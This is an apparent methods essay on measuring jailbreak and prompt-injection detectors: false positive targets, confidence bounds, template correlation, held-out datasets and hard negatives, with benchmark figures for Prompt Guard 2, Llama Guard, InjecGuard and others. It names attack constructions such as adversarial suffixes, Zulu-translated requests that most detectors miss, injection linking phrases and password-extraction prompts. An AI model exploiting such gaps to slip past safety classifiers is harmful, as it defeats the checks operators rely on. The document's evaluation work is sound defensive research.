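
The achieved false positive rate usually differs from the target. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals, used 500 harmless prompts to set a threshold for a 1% rate. The achieved rate was 1.2%. On a different kind of harmless data, it was 0.2%. The detector then caught 3% of attacks, while the best threshold for that data would have caught 25%.

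In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) show that a small gap between the target and achieved false positive rates can greatly change the measured detection rate. One of the detectors they tested, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. They set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate on real users' prompts and tested it on SAA, a family of jailbreaks that attach an adversarial suffix to a request. With Llama-2 as the guarded model, the achieved false positive rate was 5.4%, and MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts. At a false positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them.

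The harmless test set had 500 prompts, so the two false positive rates, 5.4% and 7.6%, correspond to 27 and 38 false positives. A 95% confidence interval around 27 out of 500 runs from 3.7% to 7.7%, which includes both rates. Readers given only "11.4% detection at 5% false positives" could not have known that allowing eleven more false positives would raise detection to 100%.

An average over attack families can be as misleading as a nominal rate. At the same threshold on Llama-2, MTK caught 57% of attacks on average across twelve families, but 96.3% of jailbreaks collected from the internet and 3.4% of requests translated into Zulu. Attackers choose which family to use, so the average is irrelevant once they learn that Zulu works. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting detection for each family. When they repeated the tests at a 1% false positive rate, none of the four internal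 detectors averaged more than 41.6% detection on any model, even though average AUCs reached 0.962.

### A convention from privacy research

Computer security researchers have long reported detection at very low false positive rates. The practice reached machine learning largely through work on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in a model's training data. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) criticized papers on these attacks for reporting accuracy, along with precision and recall for the training records, but not the attacks' high false alarm rates.

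*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) set a standard of reporting detection at a low false positive rate. The paper examined a simple attack that guesses an example was in the training data when the model's error on it is low. Against an image classifier, the attack was right about 60% of the time on a balanced test, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of examples with the lowest error, where it should be surest. It did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%, and at 0.1% it identified no training examples.

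Carlini and colleagues imagined two privacy attacks with the same accuracy. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while attack B is right about any given user 50.05% of the time. Only A seriously threatens anyone's privacy. They concluded that researchers should plot the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes and could optionally summarize it with the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

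A logarithmic axis gives low false positive rates more space. On a linear axis 10 centimetres wide, all rates below 0.1% fall within a tenth of a millimetre. On a logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100%, the rates from 0.01% to 0.1% take up a quarter of the width.

The standard spread to later work. Two years later, *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) described a "growing consensus" that average accuracy is not a meaningful metric for these attacks, and *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) still plots its ROC curves on logarithmic scales. A privacy researcher has since proposed that AI alignment research adopt both practices, prompted by a comparison of Anthropic's detectors for sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until a trigger appears. The detectors' AUCs were all between 97% and 99%. The published plots enlarged the range from 0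 to 5% false positives, so readers could estimate the detection rate at 1% false positives but not at 0.1%.

The precedent from membership inference only partly applies to safety classifiers. In membership inference, the attacker runs the classifier and does real damage by identifying even one person in a thousand with certainty, whereas a safety classifier with that detection rate would be nearly worthless. Safety researchers need a logarithmic axis for false positives, but a logarithmic vertical axis puts 90% and 99% detection close together, even though a classifier with 90% detection misses ten times as many attacks. A linear vertical axis is better, or a logarithmic one that shows the share of attacks missed. The curve should also stop at the lowest nonzero false positive rate the data can show, which is 0.03% with 3,000 harmless inputs.

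### PromptShield at four false positive rates

PromptShield, a benchmark by Jacob and colleagues, is a good example of this kind of reporting and of what can go wrong with it. They built it from public datasets. The harmless part contains chatbot conversations and application requests, which pair an instruction with data to apply it to. To make injections, they added a new instruction to the data, on its own, after a phrase such as "Oh, never mind, I changed my mind", after a fake answer to the original task, or after both. They also included attacks from other researchers' injection framework and from HackAPrompt, a public hacking competition.

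The training set had 20,000 examples, about half of them injections, and the test set had about 24,000. The two sets were drawn from different datasets. For example, the harmless chats came from Ultrachat in training and from LMSYS in the test. The linking phrases also differed, with ten in training and eleven others in the test, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising them.

Their best detector, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, had an AUC of 0.998. The table shows its detection rates and what they would mean for the example service if the service's traffic and its 100 daily attacks resembled the test data.

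| False positive rate | Attacks caught in the test | Wrongful flags a day | Attacks caught a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 94.8% | 10,000 | 95 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 5,000 | 88 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 1,000 | 65 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 500 | 48 |

The detector misses more than a third of attacks at the limit that ten reviewers can handle, even though its AUC is close to 1. If the scores of attacks and harmless inputs were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.998 would correspond to about 84% detection at a 0.1% false positive rate. This detector must therefore have more high-scoring harmless inputs, or more low-scoring attacks, than those distributions would produce.

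Jacob and colleagues also tested PromptGuard, whose developers had reported 71% detection at a 1% false positive rate on their own data. On PromptShield, it caught 12.8% of attacks at the same false positive rate. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% but flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs, a rate Jacob and colleagues doubt any model provider would accept.

Both figures could be right, because a detection rate at a 1% false positive rate depends on the attacks and on the harmless inputs used to set the threshold, and both differed between the two tests. There was also some confusion over PromptGuard's labels. It has separate outputs for injections and jailbreaks, and the injection output flagged even harmless inputs such as "hello!". After the developers explained how they used the labels, Jacob and colleagues scored the jailbreak output instead. An operator can't assume that PromptGuard's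 detection rate on a third kind of traffic would be either 71% or 12.8%.

The main weakness in PromptShield's results is that Jacob and colleagues set every detector's threshold on the evaluation data. They acknowledge this, writing that "In retrospect, we should have used the validation split". The comparison between detectors is still fair because they set every threshold the same way. But they tuned the thresholds to hit the false positive rates in the table, so the results don't show whether a threshold fixed in advance would have stayed near 0.1% on new data.

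The paper's validation split was too small to set a threshold at a 0.1% false positive rate. It had about 1,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless, so 0.1% of the harmless examples would be half a prompt. Following the paper's advice at that rate requires a validation set with thousands of harmless inputs.

### Coarse scores and bare labels

Some classifiers give many inputs scores very close to 1. Jacob and colleagues had to raise PromptGuard's threshold from 0.999 to 0.99988 to lower its false positive rate on PromptShield from 1.80% to 1.03%. They could not have found that threshold from scores stored to three decimal places. Storing log-odds, or probabilities at full precision, avoids the problem.

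Rounding by the classifier itself is harder to fix. Bista and colleagues asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was phishing, though the unwanted emails in the test also included ordinary spam. Over about 40,000 emails, Claude gave only 11 distinct values and GPT-4o only 10. The loosest GPT-4o threshold that kept the false positive rate within 1% on the calibration emails caught 56.4% of the unwanted test emails, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. A looser threshold caught 88.7%, but its false positive rate was 1.5%. When the limit falls in a gap like this, authors should report the operating points on either side, so that readers can see the gap and how much more a slightly higher limit would catch.

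Claude's scores caused a different failure, in which a threshold set on validation data for a 1% false positive rate flagged 4.0% of harmless test emails. For the 1,705 harmless emails in the validation set, those rates correspond to 17 and 68 emails. The gap is too large for chance, and the most likely explanation is that the rule flagged a whole block of emails with tied scores. The conformal rule, which counts every tie against flagging, gave a stricter threshold that flagged 0.8% of harmless emails and caught 87.5% of unwanted ones, down from 93.8%. Authors who report a threshold on coarse scores should say whether an input that scores exactly at the threshold counts as flagged.

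Bista and colleagues tried two ways to get finer control. Averaging three randomly sampled GPT-4o answers for each email raised the number of distinct values to 105, and the classifier caught 73.2% of spam at a false positive rate of 0.5%, but this triples the computation. Breaking ties at random raised detection to 80.0% at a false positive rate of 1.1%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw, which a spammer could exploit by resending a blocked email.

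If an interface returns only labels, as several in the comparison by Kang and colleagues did, authors cannot plot a curve. They can still report the one operating point, with the counts behind both rates, and say whether its false positive rate is within the service's limit. If the vendor offers several levels of strictness, each gives another point. To compare the interface with a classifier that returns scores, authors can match the two classifiers' false positive rates, as Mishra and colleagues did with refusals.

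### How many harmless inputs a claim needs

Suppose a classifier raises no false alarm on n harmless test inputs. If its true false positive rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives, very nearly,

p = 3 / n.

Any higher rate would have produced at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time. No false alarms in 3,000 harmless inputs therefore bounds the rate near 0.1% with 95% confidence, and a bound of 0.01% needs 30,000. If there are some false alarms, the test has to be larger:

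| False alarms | Harmless inputs needed for a bound of 0.1% | For a bound of 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 170,000 |

Planning for the top row would be a mistake. That test allows no false alarms in 3,000 harmless inputs, and a classifier with a true false positive rate of 0.03%, well below the limit of 0.1%, would fail it about 59% of the time. Researchers who expect a rate of about half the limit should plan for at least 10,000 harmless inputs.

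At a low false positive rate, the number of harmless inputs usually limits the precision of the detection estimate more than the number of attacks does. With 1,000 independent attacks and 65% detection, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way. But PromptShield's strictest threshold allows at most 12 false positives, a count compatible with true false positive rates from about 0.03% to 0.09%. Over roughly that range, the Llama detector's detection rate changes by more than 15 points.

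This probably explains an odd result in the same paper. When Jacob and colleagues increased the Llama detector's training data from 5,000 to 20,000 examples, its detection rate rose from 89.6% to 94.8% at a 1% false positive rate but fell from 50.7% to 47.5% at a 0.05% false positive rate. The drop is weak evidence that more training data made the detector worse at strict thresholds, because so few harmless prompts determine the figures at 0.05%.

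### A rise in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations

Sharma and colleagues tested their improved classifiers on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai and found that the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues later misreported this increase as the refusal rate itself. Anthropic's announcement of the Sharma paper said the increase was not statistically significant, but that depends on how one calculates the confidence interval.

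The rise amounts to 19 conversations. Sharma and colleagues computed their error bars separately for each system, as if each had received its own sample. Suppose the unguarded model refused 1% of conversations, or 50, and the guarded one refused 69 (the 1% is an assumption). The standard error of the difference between two independent samples is

√[(0.0100 × 0.9900 + 0.0138 × 0.9862) / 5,000] = 0.22 points,

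and the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.8 points. It includes zero, and would do so for any unguarded refusal rate above about 0.8%.

If both systems received the same 5,000 conversations, this calculation throws information away. What matters then is how many conversations changed sides. Let b be the number that only the guarded system refused and c the number that only the unguarded one refused. The rise is (b − c)/n, with standard error

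√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

A classifier that only ever adds refusals would give b = 19 and c = 0. The exact interval for 19 out of 5,000 is 0.23 to 0.59 points, which excludes zero. But c, the number of conversations that changed in the unexpected direction, may not be zero, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. With c = 10 and b = 29, the interval is 0.14 to 0.62 points. If b − c stays at 19, c must be at least 38 before the interval reaches zero.

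So the rise may well have been real, and authors can settle the question in one line by printing b and c. Significance is also the wrong test for an operator to apply. In the unpaired calculation, the data are compatible with a rise of 0.8 points, which would mean 8,000 more refusals a day at the example service. The upper end of the interval is what has to fit the budget. (Some of the additional refusals may have been correct, since the 5,000 conversations were ordinary traffic that nobody had checked for harmful requests.)

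### Attacks that share a template

All of these calculations assume independent inputs. Researchers often make a large attack set by putting many requests into a few templates, and a classifier that recognises a template tends to catch every attack built on it.

The usual correction is the design effect. If each template has m variants and the results of two variants of one template have correlation ρ, then

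effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 attacks made from ten templates, with 100 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same template. The effective sample size is then only about 20. A detection rate of 65% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 points, while the naive calculation, which treats all the attacks as independent, gives 3. The same problem arises when researchers run one test item several times. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for language model evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors that account for this clustering can be more than three times the naive ones.

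Tehabsim and colleagues show how strong the correlation can be. The 500 SAA prompts in the published data all contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in the suffix. To test whether this mattered, they built a new set of 850 prompts, each with a different request but the same kind of suffix.

| Guarded model | One request, 500 prompts | 850 different requests | The same 850 without suffix |
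| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Mistral | 100% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna | 2.6% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

Replacing one request with 850 hardly changed MTK's detection rate, but removing the suffix changed it completely on the two Llama models. For those models, the 850 prompts are little more than one observation about one attack construction, however diverse the requests are. PromptShield's test attacks have a similar weakness, because many of them are built from combinations of four strategies and eleven linking phrases.

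Authors can deal with this by reporting the number of distinct templates alongside the number of attacks and resampling whole templates when they compute confidence intervals. They should take the same care with harmless inputs. If 3,000 harmless requests all come from one application with one standing prompt, the absence of false alarms is weak evidence about other applications.

Resampling test inputs does not capture variation in the detector itself. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only MTK's stored examples and kept the test prompts fixed, its detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100%. They also ran the published code with 50 random seeds, and the seeds MTK's developers had chosen ranked first or second by average AUC on all four models. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose those seeds, but results from a single seed are not enough for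 a detector that varies this much.

### Detectors as hypothesis tests

Setting a threshold at a fixed false positive rate and then reporting detection follows the same procedure as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that an input is harmless, a false positive is a Type I error, and the true positive rate is the power of the test. A statistician fixes the acceptable Type I error rate first and then looks for the test with the most power.

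*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) ranks a prompt's score among the scores of its paraphrases and flags the prompt if it ranks high enough. This method controls the false positive rate exactly, for any classifier and any sample size, provided that a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable. Each prompt gets its own threshold, so a classifier that gives high scores to everything about chemistry would not flag a chemistry question for its topic alone.

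Punjabi audited five classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 150 harmless prompts from two datasets designed to provoke false alarms. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of harmless paraphrases. His calibration lowered false positive rates to between 11% and 23%, but it also lowered detection on a standard jailbreak benchmark, which had been between 36% and 100%. Detection fell to 42% for Llama Guard 4 and to between 10% and 14% for the other four, hardly more than random flagging would catch at such false positive rates.

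These results are a reason for caution about default thresholds, though prompts chosen to provoke false alarms will give higher false positive rates than ordinary traffic. The calibrated classifiers are far from usable, partly because the smallest possible p-value with m paraphrases is 1/(m + 1), so a false positive rate of 0.1% would require 999 paraphrases of every request. Punjabi also proposes a version for live use that uses split-conformal calibration, which requires a separate calibration set, as in the work of Bista and colleagues.

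The assumption that harmless prompts and their paraphrases are exchangeable is also doubtful. If they were, a harmless prompt would be equally likely to take any rank among its paraphrases, whatever the classifier, as long as there were no ties. Punjabi found that the ranks were far from uniform for all five classifiers. Unless ties explain this, it is also evidence against exchangeability, though he presents it as a fault in the classifiers. A language model's paraphrases may be more polished than what people type.

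Bista and colleagues' guarantee has the same dependence, which they quantify. If the new harmless traffic differs from the calibration data by a total variation distance of ε (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event), the false positive rate can be as high as α + ε. For an α of 0.1%, an ε of 0.001 doubles that limit to 0.2%. A guarantee of this kind is therefore a weaker substitute for measurement on current traffic when the target rate is lower.

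### Which rates to report

A false positive rate derived from a stated budget is no more arbitrary than the budget, and readers can check it against their own budgets. Some researchers object that any single rate is arbitrary, which is a fair criticism of rates chosen by convention. Tehabsim and colleagues, for example, use 5% so that readers can compare their results with earlier papers, and call 1% the stricter, deployment-oriented setting. For the example service, even 1% would mean 10,000 wrongful flags a day, ten times what its reviewers can handle.

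Researchers who build a general-purpose classifier don't know who will use it or what false positive rate those users will tolerate. They can report detection at several false positive rates, as Jacob and colleagues do, and publish the ROC curve on a logarithmic scale so that each operator can read off detection at the rate that matters to them. Carlini and colleagues consider a single low rate useful for quick comparisons, but ask researchers to publish the full curve every time.

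A stronger objection is that detection measured at one low false positive rate is noisy. Jacob and colleagues noticed that the choice of training and validation examples alone changed their detector's results, mostly at extremely low false positive rates. When two candidate classifiers' detection rates differ by a few points at a 0.05% false positive rate, a handful of harmless prompts may determine which ranks higher, so log-space AUROC is a better way to choose between them. The operator still needs to measure detection at the service's own false positive limit.

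Reducing the noise takes little manual review. The example service receives 30,000 requests every 43 minutes. Only about three of them are attacks, so a reviewer can estimate the false positive rate by reading only the requests that the classifier flags, which at 0.1% is about 30. The sample should span several weeks and many users, because requests from a single hour are likely to share applications and topics. Academic researchers rarely have access to live traffic, but public chat collections such as WildChat are large enough to establish a bound of 0.1%, at least for the kinds of conversations they contain.

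## Choosing test data that resembles deployment

A classifier's false positive rate depends on the source of the harmless inputs it is tested on. The same frozen classifier can have different false positive rates on chatbot conversations, chemists' questions and forwarded emails. Its true positive rate also depends on where the attacks come from.

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. The MTK detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the guarded model. On WildChat, the false positive rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and guarded model. The small calibration sample of 200 Dolly prompts doesn't explain these high rates, because MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat kept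 the false positive rate closer to 5%.

With Llama-2 as the guarded model, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks at a threshold set on Dolly and 57% at one set on ToxicChat. A paper that used only Dolly for its harmless data could accurately report 96.5% detection at a false positive rate of about 5%, even though the same detector would flag 23.6% of ToxicChat's harmless prompts. The rate may be lower on Dolly partly because MTK stores Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, and new Dolly prompts resemble those examples. This can't fully explain the gap, because detectors that store no Dolly prompts also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat.

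### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Researchers usually pool several public datasets, shuffle them, and train on one part and test on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the pool into five parts and test on each in turn. No test input appears in training, but nearly every test input has siblings there, from the same source and in the same format. Leave-one-dataset-out testing keeps whole sources apart:

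1. Collect datasets from different sources.
2. Set one of them aside completely.
3. Train on the others, and use only them to choose the threshold and any other settings.
4. Score the dataset that was set aside.
5. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, training a new classifier each time.
6. Report the result for each dataset as well as the pooled result.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two methods on 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets. Fomin merged two datasets of attempts to extract the same password, which left 17 to hold out. The classifier was a probe that read a language model's activations at the end of the user's message.

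On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. The share of pairs in which a harmless input outscored a malicious one therefore rose from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 11. The AUC fell by 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B. All four models had scored at least 0.996 in cross-validation, so those scores gave no indication that the AUC would fall about twice as far on the two Qwen models as on the other two.

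Six of the datasets come with their own test splits. For these, Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on new samples from a source it had trained on with its accuracy when the whole source was new:

| Dataset | Contents | Other samples from the source in training | Whole source held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction attempts | 99.5% | 79.4% |
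| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Every Enron email is harmless, so all errors on that dataset are false positives. The false positive rate was 0.8% when the probe had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it hadn't. For an operator who wants to screen a company's email, the standard test, which trains and tests on the same dataset's emails, would have understated the false positive rate by a factor of more than 20.

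Even similar-looking sources gave different results. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain requests for harmful content, but the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when it was trained without the dataset being tested. The false positive rate on sources with only harmless content ranged from 0.4% on Dolly to 17.4% on Enron.

### Recognizing the source instead of the attack

Six of the 17 datasets in Fomin's benchmark contain only malicious samples, and five contain only harmless ones. This can cause problems, as with Mosscap, whose samples are messages that try to make a chatbot reveal a password. In the benchmark, each message follows the same system prompt, which tells the model to keep the password LIGHTHOUSE secret. A classifier that has seen Mosscap in training can classify every sample correctly by treating this prompt as a sign of an attack. It would then also flag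 a question about the weather sent to the same chatbot, but the dataset contains no harmless messages that would expose this error.

A classifier that had learned nothing about attacks could reach about 90% accuracy on the whole benchmark by recognizing the source of every sample and always predicting the more common label for that source. It would correctly label every sample in the 11 single-label datasets. It would also correctly label 95% of BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, tables and code, because 95% of BIPIA is malicious.

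Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset each sample came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Authors can run this check on their own benchmark in an afternoon. If the classifier can reliably identify the sources, they should doubt any result from a random split.

It is harder to show that source recognition causes the gap. Fomin identified 14 features of the Llama model's activations whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed the mean AUC by only 0.1 points. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst remedy removed the activation directions that best identified the source. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of email injections, and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, where the injections arrive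 in a tool's response. Fomin concludes that the signals for source and for harm partly overlap, but does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Mixing labels within each source doesn't fully solve the problem either. On the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on average. Jayavibhav, which is almost exactly half malicious, had the largest drop in the table. Some of this may be because the datasets use different definitions of an attack, which no training method could fix.

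### The best threshold also moves

In an appendix to the same paper, the threshold that gives the highest F1 on a held-out dataset ranges from 0.01 for BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 for Jayavibhav. At the default threshold of 0.5, F1 is 17 points below its best value on BIPIA, 8 points below on Deepset, and less than one point below on Jayavibhav.

BIPIA's result is weak evidence about the probe, because 95% of the dataset is malicious and flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.98. Almost any mediocre classifier would get its best F1 there at a very low threshold. Class balance doesn't explain the low threshold on Deepset, where only 37% of samples are malicious and flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.54, so the probe does give many attacks in that dataset very low scores.

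Operators have to fix the threshold in advance, so they could not obtain the best F1 on every source. Authors should therefore choose one threshold on the training sources and report the false positive and false negative rates at that threshold on each held-out source.

### Four ready-made detectors on the same data

Fomin also ran four published detectors on the benchmark: Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and one each from the companies ProtectAI and Deepset. Fomin calculated the false positive rates from the harmless datasets.

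| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Password extraction caught | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |

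Deepset's detector catches 99.8% of attacks overall, but on similar traffic it would wrongly flag 824,000 of the example service's daily requests. Prompt Guard 2 would wrongly flag about 4,000, which is still four times as many as the service's ten reviewers can handle. It would also miss nearly two thirds of indirect injections.

Some of the detection rates are low because the requests fall outside what the detector is meant to catch. For example, an injection detector is right to let through a plain request for help buying a gun illegally, because the request doesn't try to override instructions. The three perfect scores on password extraction are also suspect. These detectors read the whole conversation as text, including the system prompt about the secret password. The benchmark has no harmless conversations with that prompt, so it's unclear whether the prompt alone triggers them.

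Meta reports much better results for Prompt Guard 2. According to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's own card, the larger version has an AUC of 0.998 and catches 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. Meta used a private benchmark built from datasets it had kept out of training. Since this was also a test on unseen sources, the random-split problem can't explain why Fomin found only 48.5% detection of jailbreaks. Fomin's operating point was stricter, at 0.4% false positives, which accounts for some of the difference. Fomin's jailbreaks also came mostly from WildJailbreak, which is full of role-play stories, while the model, according to the card, looks for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Because Meta's benchmark is private, outsiders can't tell how much each difference contributed.

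Meta's descriptions of Llama Prompt Guard 2 don't quite agree about indirect injections. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page says the model detects both injections and jailbreaks. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "universal jailbreak detector" and credits a separate component, which audits an agent's reasoning, with stopping indirect injections. According to the model card, Meta dropped the first version's separate "injection" label because that goal was "too broad to be useful". A developer who read only the first description would probably be surprised by the 37%.

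Mozilla.ai's measurements vary just as widely. Its documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* lists 97.3% recall on Gandalf, a set of attempts to extract a password, and an F1 of 0.235 on Deepset's dataset. If the model raised no false alarms on Deepset's dataset, its recall there was 13%.

The model card also compares detectors on AgentDojo, a test in which agents carry out tasks while reading data that may contain injections. When each detector was allowed to reduce the agent's usefulness by up to 3%, Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks, ProtectAI's detector 22.2% and Deepset's 13.5%. Deepset's detector ranks first for detection in Fomin's table but last of the three here, because this comparison limits how much a detector may disrupt harmless users.

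At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's own probe catches 66.7% of indirect injections, far more than Prompt Guard 2, but it flags 6.8% of harmless inputs. When the threshold is raised so that the probe's false positive rate matches Prompt Guard 2's 0.4%, it catches only 20.5%. The paper's figures contradict its introduction, which says that probes beat Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injections at matched false positive rates.

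### Ordinary traffic, expert questions and hard negatives

Harmless test data can come from ordinary traffic, from experts who work in the field the classifier polices, or from hard negatives, which are harmless inputs that look harmful. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues trained to block information about chemical weapons show how much the choice matters:

| Harmless data | Result |
| --- | --- |
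| 5,000 ordinary Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals than without classifiers |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% blocked in addition to the model's own refusals |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of school and university exams | 1.50% flagged |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set written for specialists | 26.05% flagged |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the last figure to the difficulty of the material. They found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness.

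An overall false positive rate can hide a group like this. If a share wₖ of harmless traffic comes from group k, and the classifier flags a share fₖ of that group, then

overall false positive rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Suppose 0.1% of the example service's harmless requests resemble the GPQA questions, and the classifier flags 26% of those and 0.07% of the other harmless requests. The overall rate is 0.096%, just within the 0.1% limit, yet the service would wrongly flag 260 of the 1,000 requests its chemists send each day. An overall rate can also hide a much higher rate for a whole application. One language-model judge that Fomin tested, instructed to act as a security analyst, flagged 18.9% of harmless inputs overall but 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

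Setting a separate false-positive limit for each source of test data protects a group of legitimate users only if the sources include that group. Sharma and colleagues allowed false positives to increase ten times as much on OR-Bench, their set of hard negatives, as on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The looser limit on OR-Bench makes sense because ordinary users seldom write such prompts. But they set no limit for specialist chemistry, and the false-positive rate on GPQA was 26%, more than five times the loosest limit they did set. Authors should identify the legitimate users whose questions come closest to the forbidden subject, and set a separate limit on a test set that represents them.

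Hard negatives can show whether a classifier relies on suspicious words. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, call this fault over-defence and built a dataset, NotInject, to measure it. They compared word frequencies to find words that are much more common in injections than in harmless prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words, which left 113, including "ignore". A language model wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, 113 of each kind, and the researchers checked them by hand. One detector flagged a question about whether a warning in some code was safe to ignore.

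All four open-source detectors that Li and Liu tested classified less than 60% of NotInject correctly. NotInject contains no attacks, so their false positive rates were above 40%. Li and Liu compare this accuracy with 50% for random guessing, but a classifier that never flags anything would get 100%. Accuracy on hard negatives therefore means little without a detection rate on attacks.

The InjecGuard paper's headline metric has this weakness too. It averages accuracy on attacks, ordinary harmless inputs and NotInject. The paper reports that its detector scores just over 83%, 30.8% better than the best earlier open-source detector, which must therefore have scored 64% or lower. A classifier that flagged nothing would average 66.7%, more than that earlier detector, because it would score 0% on attacks and 100% on the other two sets.

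InjecGuard also had an advantage on NotInject because it had trained on text in the same style. To correct its bias, Li and Liu looked for single words that it wrongly flagged, then had a language model write 1,000 harmless training examples using those words. They used the same model and instructions to write NotInject. The test sentences were new to InjecGuard, but leave-one-dataset-out testing is meant to exclude familiar styles too.

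Newer classifiers do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the false positive rate of Granite, a safety classifier from IBM, rises from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, while Qwen3Guard's rises from 0% to 3.5%. Each rate is measured on 113 sentences, so Qwen3Guard's increase comes from only four sentences. The paper's own classifier flagged none of the 339 sentences, which puts the upper bound on its false positive rate for such sentences near 0.9%. General safety classifiers may also do well on NotInject because they detect harmful subjects, and a word like "ignore" doesn't indicate one.

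Hard negatives reduce the number of requests a researcher has to collect. If one harmless request in 1,000 contained wording like NotInject's, a researcher would need about 339,000 ordinary requests to find as many examples as the 339 in NotInject. But a false positive rate measured on hard negatives can't be used to estimate daily false alarms unless the researcher also knows how common such inputs are in deployment.

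Which harmless inputs are typical also depends on the setting. "Cancel the previous order" is routine in a shop's chatbot but odd in a document that a model is summarizing. *CAPTURE* (2025) therefore places NotInject's trigger words in harmless requests within six application domains. Akinrele and Gowda used NotInject as the harmless half of one of three unfamiliar test sets. Detectors based on larger language models did best on a set of harmful requests and everyday instructions, but a simple word-frequency detector was competitive on the set with NotInject. The attacks also differed between these sets, so we can't tell how much NotInject's harmless inputs contributed to the difference in results.

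### Limits of leave-one-dataset-out testing

Holding out one dataset is a weaker test of generalization if a similar dataset stays in training. When Fomin held out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the probe could no longer train on AdvBench and be tested on HarmBench, or the reverse. Harmless prompts duplicated exactly across datasets made up 10.5% of the benchmark, and Fomin expects removing them to widen the gap. For some models, Fomin also chose which layer to read by its accuracy on the held-out data, which slightly inflates those results.

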